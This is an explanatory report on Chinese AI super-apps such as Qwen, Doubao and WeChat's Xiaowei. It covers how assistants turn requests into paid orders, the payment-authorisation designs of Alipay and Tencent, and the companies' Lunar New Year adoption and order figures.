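# Chinese AI super-apps and the delegation of everyday tasks

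## What AI super-apps are and how China came to have them

An AI super-app is a phone app in which an AI assistant can use many services on request, including to place and pay for orders. On 17 May 2026 The Economist reported that people in China were taking up such apps at a remarkable pace. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI super-apps are remaking China’s internet*, dealt mainly with three companies: Alibaba, an e-commerce group; ByteDance, which owns the short-video app Douyin; and Tencent, which runs the messaging and payment app WeChat. An office worker in Shanghai could already ask an assistant to pick a coffee, then press "confirm" and wait for the courier. On 11 May Alibaba had connected its assistant, Qwen, to its shopping app, Taobao. ByteDance was preparing a similar link between its assistant, Doubao, and Douyin, while Tencent was slowly adding a new AI model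 to WeChat.

The magazine expected "a bitter fight for dominance" because any of the three could plausibly win. Each already had many digital services that an assistant could draw on, and each had reasons to spend. Chinese consumers were not buying much, and Alibaba's adjusted operating profit from domestic e-commerce had fallen 40% in a year. The companies also feared that a phone with an agent in its operating system might come between them and their customers. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, warned of a messy "land grab".

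The article's main claims were these:

- Adoption is fast: more than 600 million people have used some form of agentic app, and AI will soon choose, buy and deliver much of what people in China consume.
- This opens a new era of the Chinese internet, and its leader is not yet settled.
- The companies say in private that advertising money does not steer their assistants' recommendations, but they may have to let it do so to make a profit.
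- Competition will keep the assistants mostly free for some time.
- AI devices threaten the existing super-apps. ByteDance's attempt at one, a phone made with the manufacturer ZTE, failed partly because Alibaba and Tencent kept it off their payment platforms. Regulators might step in if they did the same to Huawei or Xiaomi.
- Handing over decisions carries risks. The correspondent asked for a "special coffee" and got one flavoured with rose-petal vinegar.

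The adoption claim is the vaguest, because using "some form of agentic app" could mean anything from asking about the weather to booking and paying for a hotel.

### Super-apps, agents and what lies between them

A super-app combines many services in one phone app, such as messaging, payment, shopping and transport. In CNA's *Tencent built an empire on WeChat and gaming* (2026), Shanghai resident Gu Jiu describes an ordinary day in which he reads his messages, pays for his morning coffee, compares the prices of tennis courts and books one, all without leaving WeChat. Much of this depends on mini-programs, small apps that open inside WeChat and usually belong to outside businesses. Rui Ma, who founded the analysis platform Tech Buzz China, puts their number at roughly 4 million.

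None of that requires AI, because Gu finds the tennis courts and taps through the booking himself. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software. An AI super-app adds an agent that uses the services on the user's behalf, so the user can ask for a court and have the agent book it.

Companies have built AI super-apps from two starting points. Qwen and Doubao began as chatbots and later added shopping, while WeChat was a super-app for years before Tencent began adding an assistant, Xiaowei. Alibaba has taken both approaches. *Qwen-Taobao integration to boost 618 shopping* (Cheng, 2026) reports that people can buy Taobao's goods from the Qwen app or use Qwen inside Taobao. Users of AI super-apps are hard to count because someone who opens WeChat to message a friend, or Qwen for help with an essay, has not used an AI super-app in any meaningful sense.

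### Five levels of delegation

Asking how much of a task the user hands over is more useful than asking which app is open. Suppose a woman at her desk wants an iced latte for under 20 yuan.

1. Answering: she asks how a latte differs from a flat white, and the assistant explains. She finds a café and buys the drink on her own.
2. Recommending: she asks where to get one nearby, and the assistant suggests a café and a drink within her budget. The order is still her job.
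3. Preparing an order: the assistant fills the basket with the right size, her office address and a coupon. She goes through the checkout and pays.
4. Ordering after the user confirms: the assistant shows her the finished order and its price. She presses one button, and the assistant places the order and sets off the payment.
5. Ordering and paying without confirmation: she has told the assistant to get her a coffee every working day at three. It picks one, orders it and pays, and she finds out which when the courier arrives.

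In The Economist's example, the AI ordered the coffee in Shanghai only after the user confirmed. *China's tech giants are replacing the search bar with AI shopping agents* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a similar process on Taobao, where the agent searched for and compared products but the shopper approved the purchase. In both cases the AI needed approval to spend money, although it may already have chosen what to buy by the time it asked.

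These levels fit single purchases well but longer errands rather badly. Qwen's early jobs were mostly short and clearly specified, such as booking a ride home or ordering a beef rice bowl for lunch, according to 申 in *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」*. The same article describes a trial of Qwen Go, a more capable assistant that Alibaba announced in October 2026. A user remembered that a flight had been late but not which one. Qwen Go checked four orders with four airlines and found the delayed flight. It couldn't get through by telephone, so it switched to text chat, where customer service offered a voucher. When the user refused the voucher, Qwen Go argued until the airline paid 70 yuan in cash.

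The user in that case set a goal and made one decision, without approving each step. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) noted that the actions were visible on screen and that the user could stop them at any point. A tester chose to share this demonstration, so it shows what the product can do but gives very little evidence of how often it succeeds.

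### From search to super-apps to assistants

The Economist divides the history of China's internet into three periods. From the early 2000s most people reached the web through Baidu, a search engine. Google left at the end of that decade, giving Baidu a near-monopoly, which it used to push more advertising into its recommendations. Users grew tired of this just as smartphones gave them another way to get online. They moved to mobile super-apps, where they could shop, chat, pay and watch videos. AI assistants are supposed to be the third period.

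A search engine can send someone to a shop and charge the shop for the visit, but the sale happens on another company's site. Super-apps brought finding a product, paying for it and getting it delivered into one place, which gave the company running the app control of, or at least access to, every stage of the transaction. An assistant ordering a coffee needs this access, because it must have a current menu, an address, a means of payment and a courier. A company that owns the services providing all of these can connect them to its assistant without asking a rival's permission.

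The Next Web contrasted this with the United States, where it said Amazon's assistant Rufus and ChatGPT's link with the shop-software company Shopify mostly gave search-style answers and left the buying to a separate app or site. The comparison fits ChatGPT better than Amazon, which has its own shop, payments and delivery network. Still, The Straits Times' *China's Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test* gave the same explanation in November 2026 for why AI had become so much more embedded in shopping in China than in Western markets.

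It is less clear that assistants mark a new period. The Chinese tech publication 字母榜 looked at Doubao's shopping pages in November and concluded in *豆包的馅儿，是抖音商城* (2026) that ByteDance had more or less moved Douyin's mall into Doubao and would have to earn money there by the familiar methods of the mobile internet. On that view, the assistant is a new way into an existing business. It could still matter a great deal, because it is what people in the industry call an entry point, the place where a user first states a need, and its owner can steer the purchase that follows.

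### Who owns what

Alibaba comes closest to having the full set. It makes the Qwen models and app, and it owns Taobao, which lists more than four billion products, as well as the travel site Fliggy, the map and ride-hailing app Amap and the logistics company Cainiao. Payments go through Alipay, which belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Ant also has its own assistant, Lingguang, which competes with Qwen to some extent.

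ByteDance's Doubao is the most popular assistant, well ahead of Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, according to the research firm QuestMobile. ByteDance also owns Douyin, where people buy from livestreams and from an ordinary online mall. Doubao's newest shopping function uses Douyin's systems for settlement, refunds and after-sales service, according to IT之家's *消息称豆包灰度测试“豆包购物”，配有一级功能入口*. It sells restaurant vouchers and event tickets as well as goods.

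Tencent has the audience, with 1.449 billion monthly active accounts across WeChat and its Chinese version, Weixin, and a payment system that people use all day, but it mostly lacks shops. If Xiaowei orders a coffee, it will probably do so through the mini-program of the delivery company Meituan or the coffee chain Luckin, the examples that the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) gives in *小微日活3000万*. The Economist's picture of giants with everything under one roof therefore suits Alibaba better than Tencent, whose assistant depends on the cooperation of other businesses.

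Some of those businesses have assistants too. Meituan, the largest on-demand delivery platform, put an AI companion in the middle of its app's navigation bar in January 2026. The retailer JD.com has offered AI shopping help since 2023. Baidu, which dominated the search period, has lately drawn more notice for DuMate, a workplace agent, than for any tool that handles everyday tasks such as ordering food.

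### Launches from November 2025 to December 2026

- November 2025: Alibaba relaunched its assistant app as Qwen, the starting point given in 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026).
- December 2025: ByteDance upgraded Doubao to handle tasks such as booking tickets through Douyin.
- January 2026: the Qwen app began to take orders. 每日经济新闻's *“千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026) lists shopping, rides and parcel delivery among its functions from early in the year. Lunar New Year promotions followed in February.
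- March 2026: ByteDance started testing purchases and payment inside Doubao, so that buyers no longer had to jump to Douyin.
- 11 May 2026: Alibaba announced the full link between Qwen and Taobao.
- June 2026: Tencent began testing Xiaowei, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*. The same month brought news that WeChat would accept commands from phone makers' assistants, including those of Huawei and Xiaomi, which Chang (2026), in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, called a reversal of its earlier reluctance.
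- August 2026: Alibaba opened the Qwen app to other companies' agents. One from the courier SF Express can recall a saved address and arrange a delivery, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026).
- 22 September 2026: Alibaba offered phone makers a package for building agents into their devices, which Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, announced on the company's news site.
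- 13 October 2026: Alibaba announced Qwen Go.
- October 2026: Doubao users gained access to Douyin livestreams and could order and pay without leaving the app, as 字母榜's *为了带货，豆包先开口了* (2026) found.
- 24 November 2026: ByteDance opened a public test of Xiaodou, a separate personal assistant.
- December 2026: Apple's date for the public release of its AI features in China, with Qwen as its local partner.

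By late November, simple ordering was well established at Alibaba and ByteDance, but access to more ambitious agents was still limited. Alibaba was admitting people to Qwen Go from a waiting list. Apple's release promised to bring Qwen to the iPhone, though CNA's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* described features that included call translation and proofreading but not the latest version of the assistant Siri.

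Doubao could sell things to its users and had begun sending them shopping coupons unprompted, but only some users could see the "Doubao Shopping" entry in its menu. Xiaodou required an invitation code and connected to several outside services, including Amap, which belongs to ByteDance's rival Alibaba. In one trial reported in 世界新聞網's *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口*, Xiaodou found a voucher in a user's past Douyin orders, checked its current price and found that it had not dropped. This was useful, but it counts as an answer on the scale above.

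Tencent was furthest behind its own plan. It had aimed to release Xiaowei fully in the third quarter, but the company's results of 18 November, 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), still described a limited test, though one that was now wider and more closely tied to mini-programs and WeChat shops. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, which 卫夕指北 calculates as about 2% of WeChat's audience. This slightly understates Xiaowei's share because it compares daily users with monthly accounts. IT之家's *腾讯大幅削减元宝投入* (2026) reports that Tencent had meanwhile sharply cut its spending on Yuanbao, which its president, Martin Lau, admitted had been less successful than the company expected. Lau also said Tencent was deliberately keeping Xiaowei weaker than Muse, the personal agent from the American company Meta, so that all of WeChat's users could eventually have it. He expected Xiaowei to catch up in a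 year to 18 months.

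## How an assistant turns a request into a paid order

A language model produces text, so an assistant has to make tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, to act on a request like "a coffee under 30 yuan, not too sweet, nearby". One call lists the branches in the area, another searches a menu and a third creates the order. Businesses have begun to package these tools as "skills", which contain functions an assistant can use and written instructions about when to use them.

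Luckin opened its ordering system to any AI agent on 9 June 2026, as 懒人 reported in *我花7万token点了杯咖啡*. Luckin's skill, which Implexa's *My Coffee* reproduces, describes the whole purchase, including what the assistant should do when a detail is missing or the price changes.

### One coffee, from request to refund

The assistant first turns ordinary words into settings that the shop's software accepts. Luckin offers five sugar levels, from standard to no added sugar, so the assistant must pick one for "not too sweet" or ask the user. The price limit is harder to apply because Luckin's search function accepts a branch and a search phrase but no maximum price. The assistant has to compare the results with the 30 yuan limit itself.

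If a customer asks for something "nearby" without giving a location, the assistant should ask for an address, a shopping district or the name of a branch, requesting only one missing detail at a time. It may estimate the location from the internet connection only if it is running on the customer's own device or in a trusted local setting, and even then the estimate is accurate only to the nearest city or district. Tencent Cloud's guide to mini-program skills similarly recommends that developers state where each value must come from and forbid the model to make one up, so that it asks the customer instead.

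Luckin's system then returns a list of branches, and the assistant shows the customer the first five. It is not allowed to assume that she wants the nearest one. Once she has picked a branch, the assistant searches its menu. For a request as broad as "a coffee", it takes the closest match, or asks her to choose if the results are too ambiguous. It then looks up the drink's options and switches to the version with less sugar.

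Ranking matters little here because every result is a Luckin coffee, but it matters much more when an assistant chooses among competing shops. Qwen suggests nearby options, compares their prices and applies the best promotion, according to The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China* (2026). A shop that Qwen leaves out of its suggestions has little chance of making the sale.

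Before it creates an order, Luckin's assistant shows the customer the branch, the drink, the options and an estimated price, and asks her to confirm. After she confirms, it requests a preview, which returns the original price, the discount, the amount due and any coupon codes. If the amount due is no higher than the estimate and the other details match, the assistant creates the order, passing on the coupon codes, without asking again. If the estimate was 18 yuan and the final price is 21, the assistant has to go back to the customer even when 21 is well within her budget, because Luckin's rule is based on the estimate, not her budget.

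The assistant then displays a QR code and a link, and she pays. Until she has paid, it may not give her a collection code or say when the coffee will be ready. After payment, it can check the order and pass on the code. She has to fetch the coffee because Luckin's skill handles collection only. If she asks for delivery, the assistant says this is unavailable and offers collection instead.

The same skill can cancel an order if it has the order number. Tencent CloudBase's *Integrate WeChat Pay Skill* sets out a sequence for refunds. The assistant first checks the order's status. If the customer has paid, it can request a refund of up to the order's total. If she hasn't, it should close the order instead. The assistant must take the order number from the original transaction, because a model can easily make up a plausible number that matches no order or matches someone else's.

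Many of these safeguards are written instructions to the model, such as not to skip the preview, and they work only if the model follows them. Others are harder to get around. The shop's server needs a valid product code to create an order, and the customer pays on a separate screen. Tencent Cloud's guide advises developers not to trust the values an AI supplies, and to have the server check that a record belongs to the customer before changing it.

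### Three ways to reach the shop

#### Inside one company

Alibaba (2026) announced on 15 January that the Qwen app could use Taobao, Taobao Instant Commerce, Alipay, Fliggy and Amap. Qwen could already order the coffee at that point, because Taobao Instant Commerce delivers food, drinks and other goods quickly. The customer describes what she wants, Qwen finds it, she confirms, and Alipay takes the payment. The 11 May link extended this to Taobao's full catalogue. According to KrASIA (2026), Alibaba turned functions that Taobao had built up over more than 20 years into skills that Qwen could call, including search, price comparison, delivery tracking and returns.

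This route needs a company that owns the services, or at least controls them enough to rebuild them for an AI. It also needs a model trained extensively on real shopping, because depending on the request, the model should compare prices, order straight away or suggest that the customer think again. Earlier voice assistants could not do this. Between 2014 and 2018, KrASIA notes, people could shop through Amazon's Alexa only with simple repeat orders that named the category, brand and quantity, so a request for something "not too sweet" would have failed.

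Owning the catalogue helps with search too. The software company Adobe analysed American retail sites in March 2026 and found that language models could read only 66% of the content on product pages, according to Huxiu's *从今年双十一望向2030* (2026). Images and irregular layouts hide much of the rest. An assistant that queries Taobao's database directly should avoid some of this problem, but only if sellers have filled in the database properly. Huxiu reports that the 2026 Singles Day sale on Alibaba's Tmall included 72 million products, and small sellers may struggle to keep such detailed records without help.

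The drawback is that the assistant can sell only what its owner's services offer. The same limit applies to ByteDance's Doubao, which uses this route to sell goods and vouchers through Douyin.

#### Through an outside business

Xiaowei works through other companies' mini-programs. In an example from WeChat's developer guide, a customer asks for a latte with less sugar. Her message goes to Tencent's AI servers, where the model loads the coffee shop's skill and chooses the function that prepares an order. The WeChat app on her phone runs that function, identifies her and contacts the shop's own server, which creates the order. The order details go back to the model, which has the app show them on a card. She taps "confirm payment", WeChat Pay opens, and a second card shows the result.

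Tencent supplies the model, the login and the payment system, while the shop keeps its menu, prices and orders. The shop's developers must write the functions, describe them for the model and design the cards. Cheng (2026), in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*, reports that Tencent also offers an automatic mode, and that in either mode a business must give permission before the AI can use its mini-program.

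When Tencent began testing Xiaowei in June, a reporter from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai used it to order a milk tea, specifying the shop, drink, temperature and sugar. Zheng (2026), in *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout*, reports that the assistant took about a minute to produce a link to the right tea with the right amount of sugar, leaving only the payment to confirm. That is quick for an AI working through several systems, but a regular customer could probably reorder her usual drink about as fast by hand.

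A business can also offer its skill to assistants outside any one super-app. Meituan did this on 26 May 2026 with its errand service, in which a courier fetches or delivers something for the customer. Lu reports in *China's Meituan Opens Errand Ordering System to Multiple AI Assistants* that people can place an errand order through several outside assistants without opening Meituan's app. Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, told Yicai that Meituan was turning things it already does well, such as taking orders and scheduling couriers, into parts that other companies' assistants can use, rather than selling AI models.

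Meituan expects long-term use of its skill to depend on how many people adopt "Claw", meaning OpenClaw and similar agents that people install to carry out tasks for them. People in China nickname these agents "lobsters". Using them still takes some technical patience. To order through Luckin's command-line tool, 懒人 had to log in to a Luckin account and supply an access key for a separate AI model, because Luckin does not provide the model. Ordering the coffee in the article's title used 70,000 tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.

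Connecting any agent to any shop also creates security problems that a closed system mostly avoids. Luckin's skill needs a token, a code that lets the agent act on the customer's account, and the agent may look for it in earlier messages or in a file on the customer's computer. The security scan in ClawHub's *My Coffee* listed this search as a medium risk. It also included a warning that an ordinary phrase such as "buy a cup of coffee" could start the ordering process when the user was only chatting.

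#### By working the screen

A screen-operating agent can, in principle, order the coffee without any help from the shop. It takes a screenshot, works out what is on it and chooses one action, such as tapping the search box. It then takes another screenshot to check that the action worked, and chooses the next one. To order the coffee, it might have to repeat this cycle to open the app, close an advertisement, choose a branch, type "latte", find the sugar setting and stop at the payment page.

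Several Chinese companies have built AI systems that operate apps through the screen. ByteDance's UI-TARS takes only screenshots of the device as input and returns actions such as clicks, swipes and typed text. Alibaba's Mobile-Agent-v2 uses three agents. One keeps track of the plan, one chooses the next action, and one checks the result for mistakes. AutoGLM, from the AI company Zhipu, separates deciding what to press from finding it on the screen, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

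The checking is necessary because small errors add up over a long task. If an order takes 20 actions and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time but can't correct mistakes, the chance of completing the order without an error is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Roughly one order in three would go wrong. An agent that notices a mistaken tap and goes back will do better. A tool call avoids most of the problem because a single request to create an order replaces many of the taps.

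The agent also needs permission to view and tap the screen, which usually has to come from the phone's maker or operating system, and it needs apps that allow an agent to operate them. ByteDance and ZTE had the screen permission on their phone but lacked apps that allowed this.

### What the customer authorises when an AI pays

The Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, a set of common rules that Alipay introduced for AI shopping, supports two ways of paying. With instant payment, the customer chooses something by talking to the assistant and confirms the order, and Alipay pays. This is how she would buy the coffee in Qwen, which adopted the protocol on 15 January 2026. With delegated authorisation, she sets conditions in advance, such as the time of the order, a spending limit and preferred merchants, and the AI can then buy without asking her again.

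Alipay has been more cautious in the products it has built on this idea. On Taobao, a shopper can choose a pair of leggings, set a target price and pass an identity check. The AI then watches the price and places the order without further confirmation once the price falls to the target. The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao* reports that each authorisation covers only one purchase. Someone who wanted a coffee at three every working day would need a new authorisation each time. Alipay plans to cover repeat purchases, commuting and utility bills, but has given no date.

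Alipay customers can also let OpenClaw and similar agents pay for them, including some from foreign companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers must switch the service on, verify their identity and then authorise every payment (Alipay, 2026). Alipay's account protection programme, "Full Compensation", covers these purchases. Alipay's announcement gives no maximum payment in yuan, but customers can in effect set their own limit if they read each payment request before approving it.

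Some of Alipay's protection again depends on written instructions. One of its skills lets agents pay for web pages and data. The agent shows a payment link, which usually lasts about five minutes, and must wait until the user says she has paid. Alipay forbids the agent to invent a successful payment or reuse an old one as proof. The more important protection is that the link leads to Alipay's own app, where the user approves the transaction. An agent that ignored the instructions still could not complete the payment without her approval.

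Alipay added an "AI Wallet" on 26 May 2026. It lets users authorise agents' tasks before and during payment and review the records afterwards, as Chen reported in *China’s Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping*. The strength of such controls is hard for an outsider to judge. eCommerceNews Asia noted that one Alipay announcement about its controls for delegated payments lacked detailed technical specifications.

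Tencent is stricter than Alipay. Xiaowei cannot pay, transfer money or send a message until the user confirms the action by hand, according to Leikeji's *WeChat's AI assistant Xiao Wei debuts*, which described the test version in August 2026. Tencent has also restricted how a payment can start. In the original design, after the customer tapped "confirm payment", the model called a function that opened WeChat Pay. Functions that the model calls have been unable to do this since 3 July, according to WeChat's change log for developers. The payment request now has to come from a card in the conversation or a page in the mini-program. The same restriction applies to choosing an address, making a phone call and scanning a code. The model can still prepare the wrong order if it misunderstands the customer.

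Neither company's main Chinese service has gone as far as Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* advertises. Alipay+ links wallets from different companies and countries, and its protocol would let an agent pay in the background within a budget, without the customer manually confirming every small purchase. This seems sensible for a coffee, since the customer can lose at most the price of the drink. But over a month of small purchases, she would have to rely on the budget and the records to notice a mistake.

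### How much each product does today

On the five-level scale, most of these products prepare an order or place it after the user confirms. Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart when the assistant creates the order but the user pays on another screen.

| Product | What the user still has to do | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with Taobao Instant Commerce | Choose an option and confirm the payment | 4 |
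| Taobao's delegated purchase | Choose the item, set the price and verify her identity in advance | 5, for one purchase only |
| OpenClaw-type agents with Alipay | Confirm the order and authorise each payment | 4 |
| Luckin's skill | Choose the branch, confirm the drink and pay by QR code | Between 3 and 4 |
| Xiaowei with mini-programs | Check the order and confirm the payment | Between 3 and 4 |
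| Doubao with Douyin | Order and pay inside the Doubao app | At least 3 |
| Meituan's errand skill | Give the instruction; Meituan's announcement focused on ordering, not on payment | At least 3 |

Taobao's delegated purchase is the only one here that clearly reaches level 5, and it does so because the task is narrow. The shopper has already decided what to buy and what to pay, so the AI only has to wait for the right moment. Qwen's coffee order is at a lower level but gives the AI more discretion, since it can choose the shop and the drink. A high level of delegation therefore does not always mean the AI made the important decision.

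Personal agents such as Qwen Go take on tasks for which no shop has written a function. TechNode reported that the October trials included shopping refunds, car-service appointments and sports-venue bookings, as well as the flight-delay claim. To book a car service, an agent needs to know when both the owner and the garage are free. To get a refund, it must find the order, work out whether the customer qualifies and persuade whoever handles the request. The agent often has to use the channels that a company set up for human customers, as Qwen Go did with the airline.

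Price protection, a more regular kind of claim, means that a shop refunds the difference if its price falls soon after a purchase. The agent must find the old order, look up the current price for exactly the same item and apply before the deadline. Xiaodou's check of a Douyin voucher covered the first two steps.

Claims may be easier to delegate than purchases because a failed claim usually leaves the customer no worse off. The agent can still harm the user by accepting a poor offer. If Qwen Go had accepted the airline's voucher without asking, it would have finished sooner, but the user would not have received the cash. The user can watch and step in, but a user who has to watch the whole negotiation saves less time than the demonstration suggests.

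### The American protocols and ChatGPT's retreat

American AI companies have mostly tried to connect assistants to shops owned by other companies. OpenAI wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol for this, Google wrote the Universal Commerce Protocol, and Microsoft offers Copilot Checkout. In all three, Huxiu explains, the shop remains the "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale, and its existing systems handle the order and the payment. Google is working through a consortium. Caixin Global's *AI agents ignite global battle for the future of payments* (2026) describes three Google protocols that together cover shopping from start to finish and secure authorisation. It also describes a demonstration in which Gemini planned a child's birthday and bought the supplies within the chat.

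A protocol saves work by giving assistants and shops one format, so each has to connect only once. Ten assistants and a thousand shops then need 1,010 connections, instead of the 10,000 they might need if every assistant connected to every shop separately. But an early protocol is not very useful to anyone, because shops have little reason to join until customers buy through assistants, and customers have little reason to try that until they can find the shops.

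OpenAI launched Instant Checkout with Shopify in September 2025 so that users could pay for goods within a ChatGPT conversation. It pulled back in March 2026. KrASIA first reports that OpenAI decided to abandon the feature, but later in the same article, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI decided to scale it back and reassess it, so it is not clear that OpenAI gave up on the idea altogether. Too few merchants had connected to the feature, and tests showed that people preferred to use ChatGPT to research products rather than buy them.

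A popular explanation is that China has moved faster because one company owns the assistant, the shop and the payment system. Common ownership would have helped with the first of those two reasons, since Alibaba could give Qwen a huge catalogue without waiting for millions of sellers to sign up, but it would not have made people want to buy inside a chat.

The dates partly support this explanation. Qwen was taking orders in January 2026, using services owned by Alibaba or its affiliate. Tencent, which needed other businesses to take part, published its rules for mini-program developers only on 8 June and was still running a limited test of Xiaowei in November. Even Alipay's supposedly open protocol began mostly with Alibaba businesses. Of the five partners The Paypers names, four belong to Alibaba: the Qwen app, Taobao Instant Commerce, the ticket seller Damai and the Bailian AI platform.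 The fifth is Rokid, which makes smart glasses.

Chinese companies have connected their services despite separate ownership. Cheng lists JD.com, Meituan, KFC China, the travel company Trip.com and the phone maker Honor among the first partners in WeChat's trial. JD.com and Meituan might have been expected to stay out because they have their own assistants. Luckin and Meituan have gone further by opening services to assistants that neither they nor Tencent control. Ownership may also only partly explain Tencent's delay, since Tencent has to build something that works for more than a billion people and has chosen to be careful about payments.

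Amazon also owns every step from shop to delivery, and it doesn't fit the explanation well either. More than 250 million people had used its assistant, Rufus, by the end of 2025, but if common ownership were enough, Amazon should have led everyone. KrASIA attributes some of Rufus's weaknesses to the quality of Amazon's own AI model. That would mean a company needs a good model as well as a good shop, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test, because Alibaba is then almost the only company with both.

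A better explanation for WeChat is that its businesses already shared a login and a way to pay. When the customer orders her latte, WeChat can identify her and open WeChat Pay, although Tencent does not own the coffee shop. Mini-programs offered both long before the assistant arrived. Tencent could therefore ask merchants to add an AI to something they already used, while OpenAI had to ask them to adopt something new. In both systems the shop keeps the order, so WeChat is closer to the American protocols than the usual contrast between open America and closed China suggests. The biggest difference is that one company runs WeChat and decides who may join.

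Under any of these arrangements, people may still not want the service once they have it. Fu Weigang, who heads the SIFL Institute, a Chinese research organisation, told Cheng that users still hesitated to let AI make decisions for them and that many automated functions had not yet proved useful, apart from the appeal of low prices. OpenAI found similar reluctance when it tested Instant Checkout, and Alibaba does not remove that reluctance by owning the shop.

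## What the companies' own figures show

Alibaba's best evidence that people will order through an assistant comes from the Lunar New Year of February 2026, when it paid them to try it. The largest order totals date from those few weeks. Since then, the companies have mostly published user counts, which are easier to present favorably.

### The Lunar New Year giveaway

On Monday 2 February Alibaba announced a "Spring Festival Treat Plan" for Qwen with a budget of 3 billion yuan (about $430 million). TechNode called it the company's largest investment ever in a Spring Festival campaign. The plan offered large cash gifts and free orders from Taobao Instant Commerce, Fliggy, Damai and the supermarket chain Hema. The free orders covered groceries, film tickets, flights and hotels as well as drinks.

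The first phase began on Friday 6 February, two days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, met the Qwen team. According to *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026), people who downloaded the app received a 25-yuan coupon for milk tea or holiday goods. They earned more for each friend they recruited, and anyone who recruited three in a day entered a draw for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. A second phase, from 13 February, offered cash gifts of up to 2,888 yuan.

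Milk tea was a sensible product to start with because it is cheap, people buy it on impulse, and a mistake with the sugar matters little. Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 drink shops accepted the voucher, including the chains Heytea, Nayuki and Luckin. Qwen quickly reached the top of the free-app ranking in Apple's Chinese App Store.

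Alibaba told Yicai that it had given away more than a million tea coupons in under three hours. By then people in several parts of China could not open the campaign page, and the company said it was "urgently adding resources". A Caixin photograph from Zhengzhou, in Henan province, shows delivery drivers lined up outside a milk-tea shop that day, and Caixin's AI-generated digest mentions delays at chains such as Heytea.

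Alibaba said people placed 10 million orders in the first nine hours. On Sunday, Qwen announced on the social network Weibo that it was overloaded, asked users to give it a break, and temporarily stopped issuing coupons. On Monday it refused repeated requests from Reuters reporters to buy things, according to GDN Online. One refusal blamed everyone's "enthusiasm for experiencing AI shopping". Qwen added that people could still redeem their coupons until 28 February. The order count reflects the capacity of Alibaba's systems as well as demand for free drinks, and it might have been higher without the outage.

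Tencent and Baidu spent less. Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan in cash gifts for users of Yuanbao, and Baidu set aside 500 million yuan for users of its assistant, Wenxin. ByteDance's cloud unit became the exclusive AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala on state television, which brought Doubao to hundreds of millions of viewers. Alibaba tied much of its money to purchases, so its campaign produced orders as well as downloads.

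Tencent's experience suggests that user counts taken just after a giveaway can be a poor measure of a product's success. When its campaign ended on 18 February, the company announced that Yuanbao had more than 50 million daily users and 114 million monthly users, as IT之家 recalled in November. Tencent later cut the assistant's budget.

### What 200 million orders amount to

Qwen's reported total for the first six days of the campaign was 120 million orders. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Reports Solid Progress in AI + Cloud* gives nearly 200 million for the whole New Year holiday, covering shopping, travel and entertainment. These totals count orders rather than people or drinks. One person can place several orders, and one order can be large. DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿* gives the example of someone asking Qwen for 40 cups from the tea chain Chagee. Alibaba also says only that the app "facilitated"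 the orders, which could include some that people finished elsewhere.

Alibaba does not say when its count for the holiday total started. If the total includes the campaign's first six days, which averaged 20 million orders each and ended before the public holiday began, fewer than 80 million orders came afterwards, and the daily rate must have dropped considerably. That would be unsurprising, since Alibaba had moved from drink coupons to cash gifts. If the total covers only the public holiday, the campaign produced far more than 200 million orders.

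#### Alipay's 120 million and Qwen's 120 million

Alipay reported a suspiciously similar number, 120 million AI-agent transactions in one week of February. The Next Web describes these as completed purchases that people ordered and paid for within a chatbot conversation.

These are probably mostly the same purchases as Qwen's 120 million. Qwen takes payment through Alipay, and it is hard to think of another assistant connected to Alipay that could have sold so much in a week.

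The two counts still don't cover exactly the same purchases. Alipay counted payments over a week, and Qwen counted orders over six days. An order that a coupon covered completely might not appear as a payment, and a purchase through another assistant would appear only in Alipay's count. Neither company has given a breakdown, so the overlap is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Adding the two figures to get 240 million AI purchases would probably count most of them twice.

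#### Fifteen yuan an order

Dividing the campaign's budget by its orders gives a rough idea of the subsidy:

3,000,000,000 yuan ÷ 200,000,000 orders = 15 yuan an order

Alibaba says roughly 140 million people had tried AI shopping by the end of February. Dividing the same budget by that number gives about 21 yuan per person.

The calculation counts the whole 3 billion yuan as discounts on orders, but only part of it was. If half went to cash gifts, the subsidy falls to 7.50 yuan an order. The 3 billion was also an announced budget, and Alibaba may have spent more or less. Tea shops and Alibaba's delivery business may have offered their own discounts too, which would have added to the subsidy customers received.

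The coupon's face value gives a firmer limit, since 3 billion yuan covers 120 million coupons at 25 yuan each. Even if Alibaba had spent the entire budget on them, almost 80 million of the holiday's orders would have been subsidized by less than 25 yuan. Some of those orders may have been for cheaper drinks or had smaller discounts, and some people may have paid full price. This last group is of most interest because it includes the people who used Qwen when they had no special reason to, but the published figures do not give its size.

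### From 140 million first tries to 250 million

Alibaba changed its measure in March, when its *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) stated that about 140 million people had had their "first AI-driven shopping experience" through the Qwen app by the end of February. The company included food, groceries, tickets and travel bookings. It did not define an "experience", so it is unclear whether the figure includes people who asked for something but did not buy it.

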